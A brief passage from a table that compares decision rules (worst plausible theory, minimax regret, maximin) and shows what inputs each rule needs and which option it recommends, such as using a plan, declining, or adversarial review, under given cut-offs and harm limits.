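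| Worst plausible theory | Theories, their plausibility, a cut-off and a limit on harm | With the three theories above and a limit of 2%, using the plan if the cut-off is 10%, declining if it is 4% |
| Minimax regret | Payoffs of every available option | Declining, or adversarial review if the harm is 100 |
| Maximin | The worst payoff of each option | Declining |
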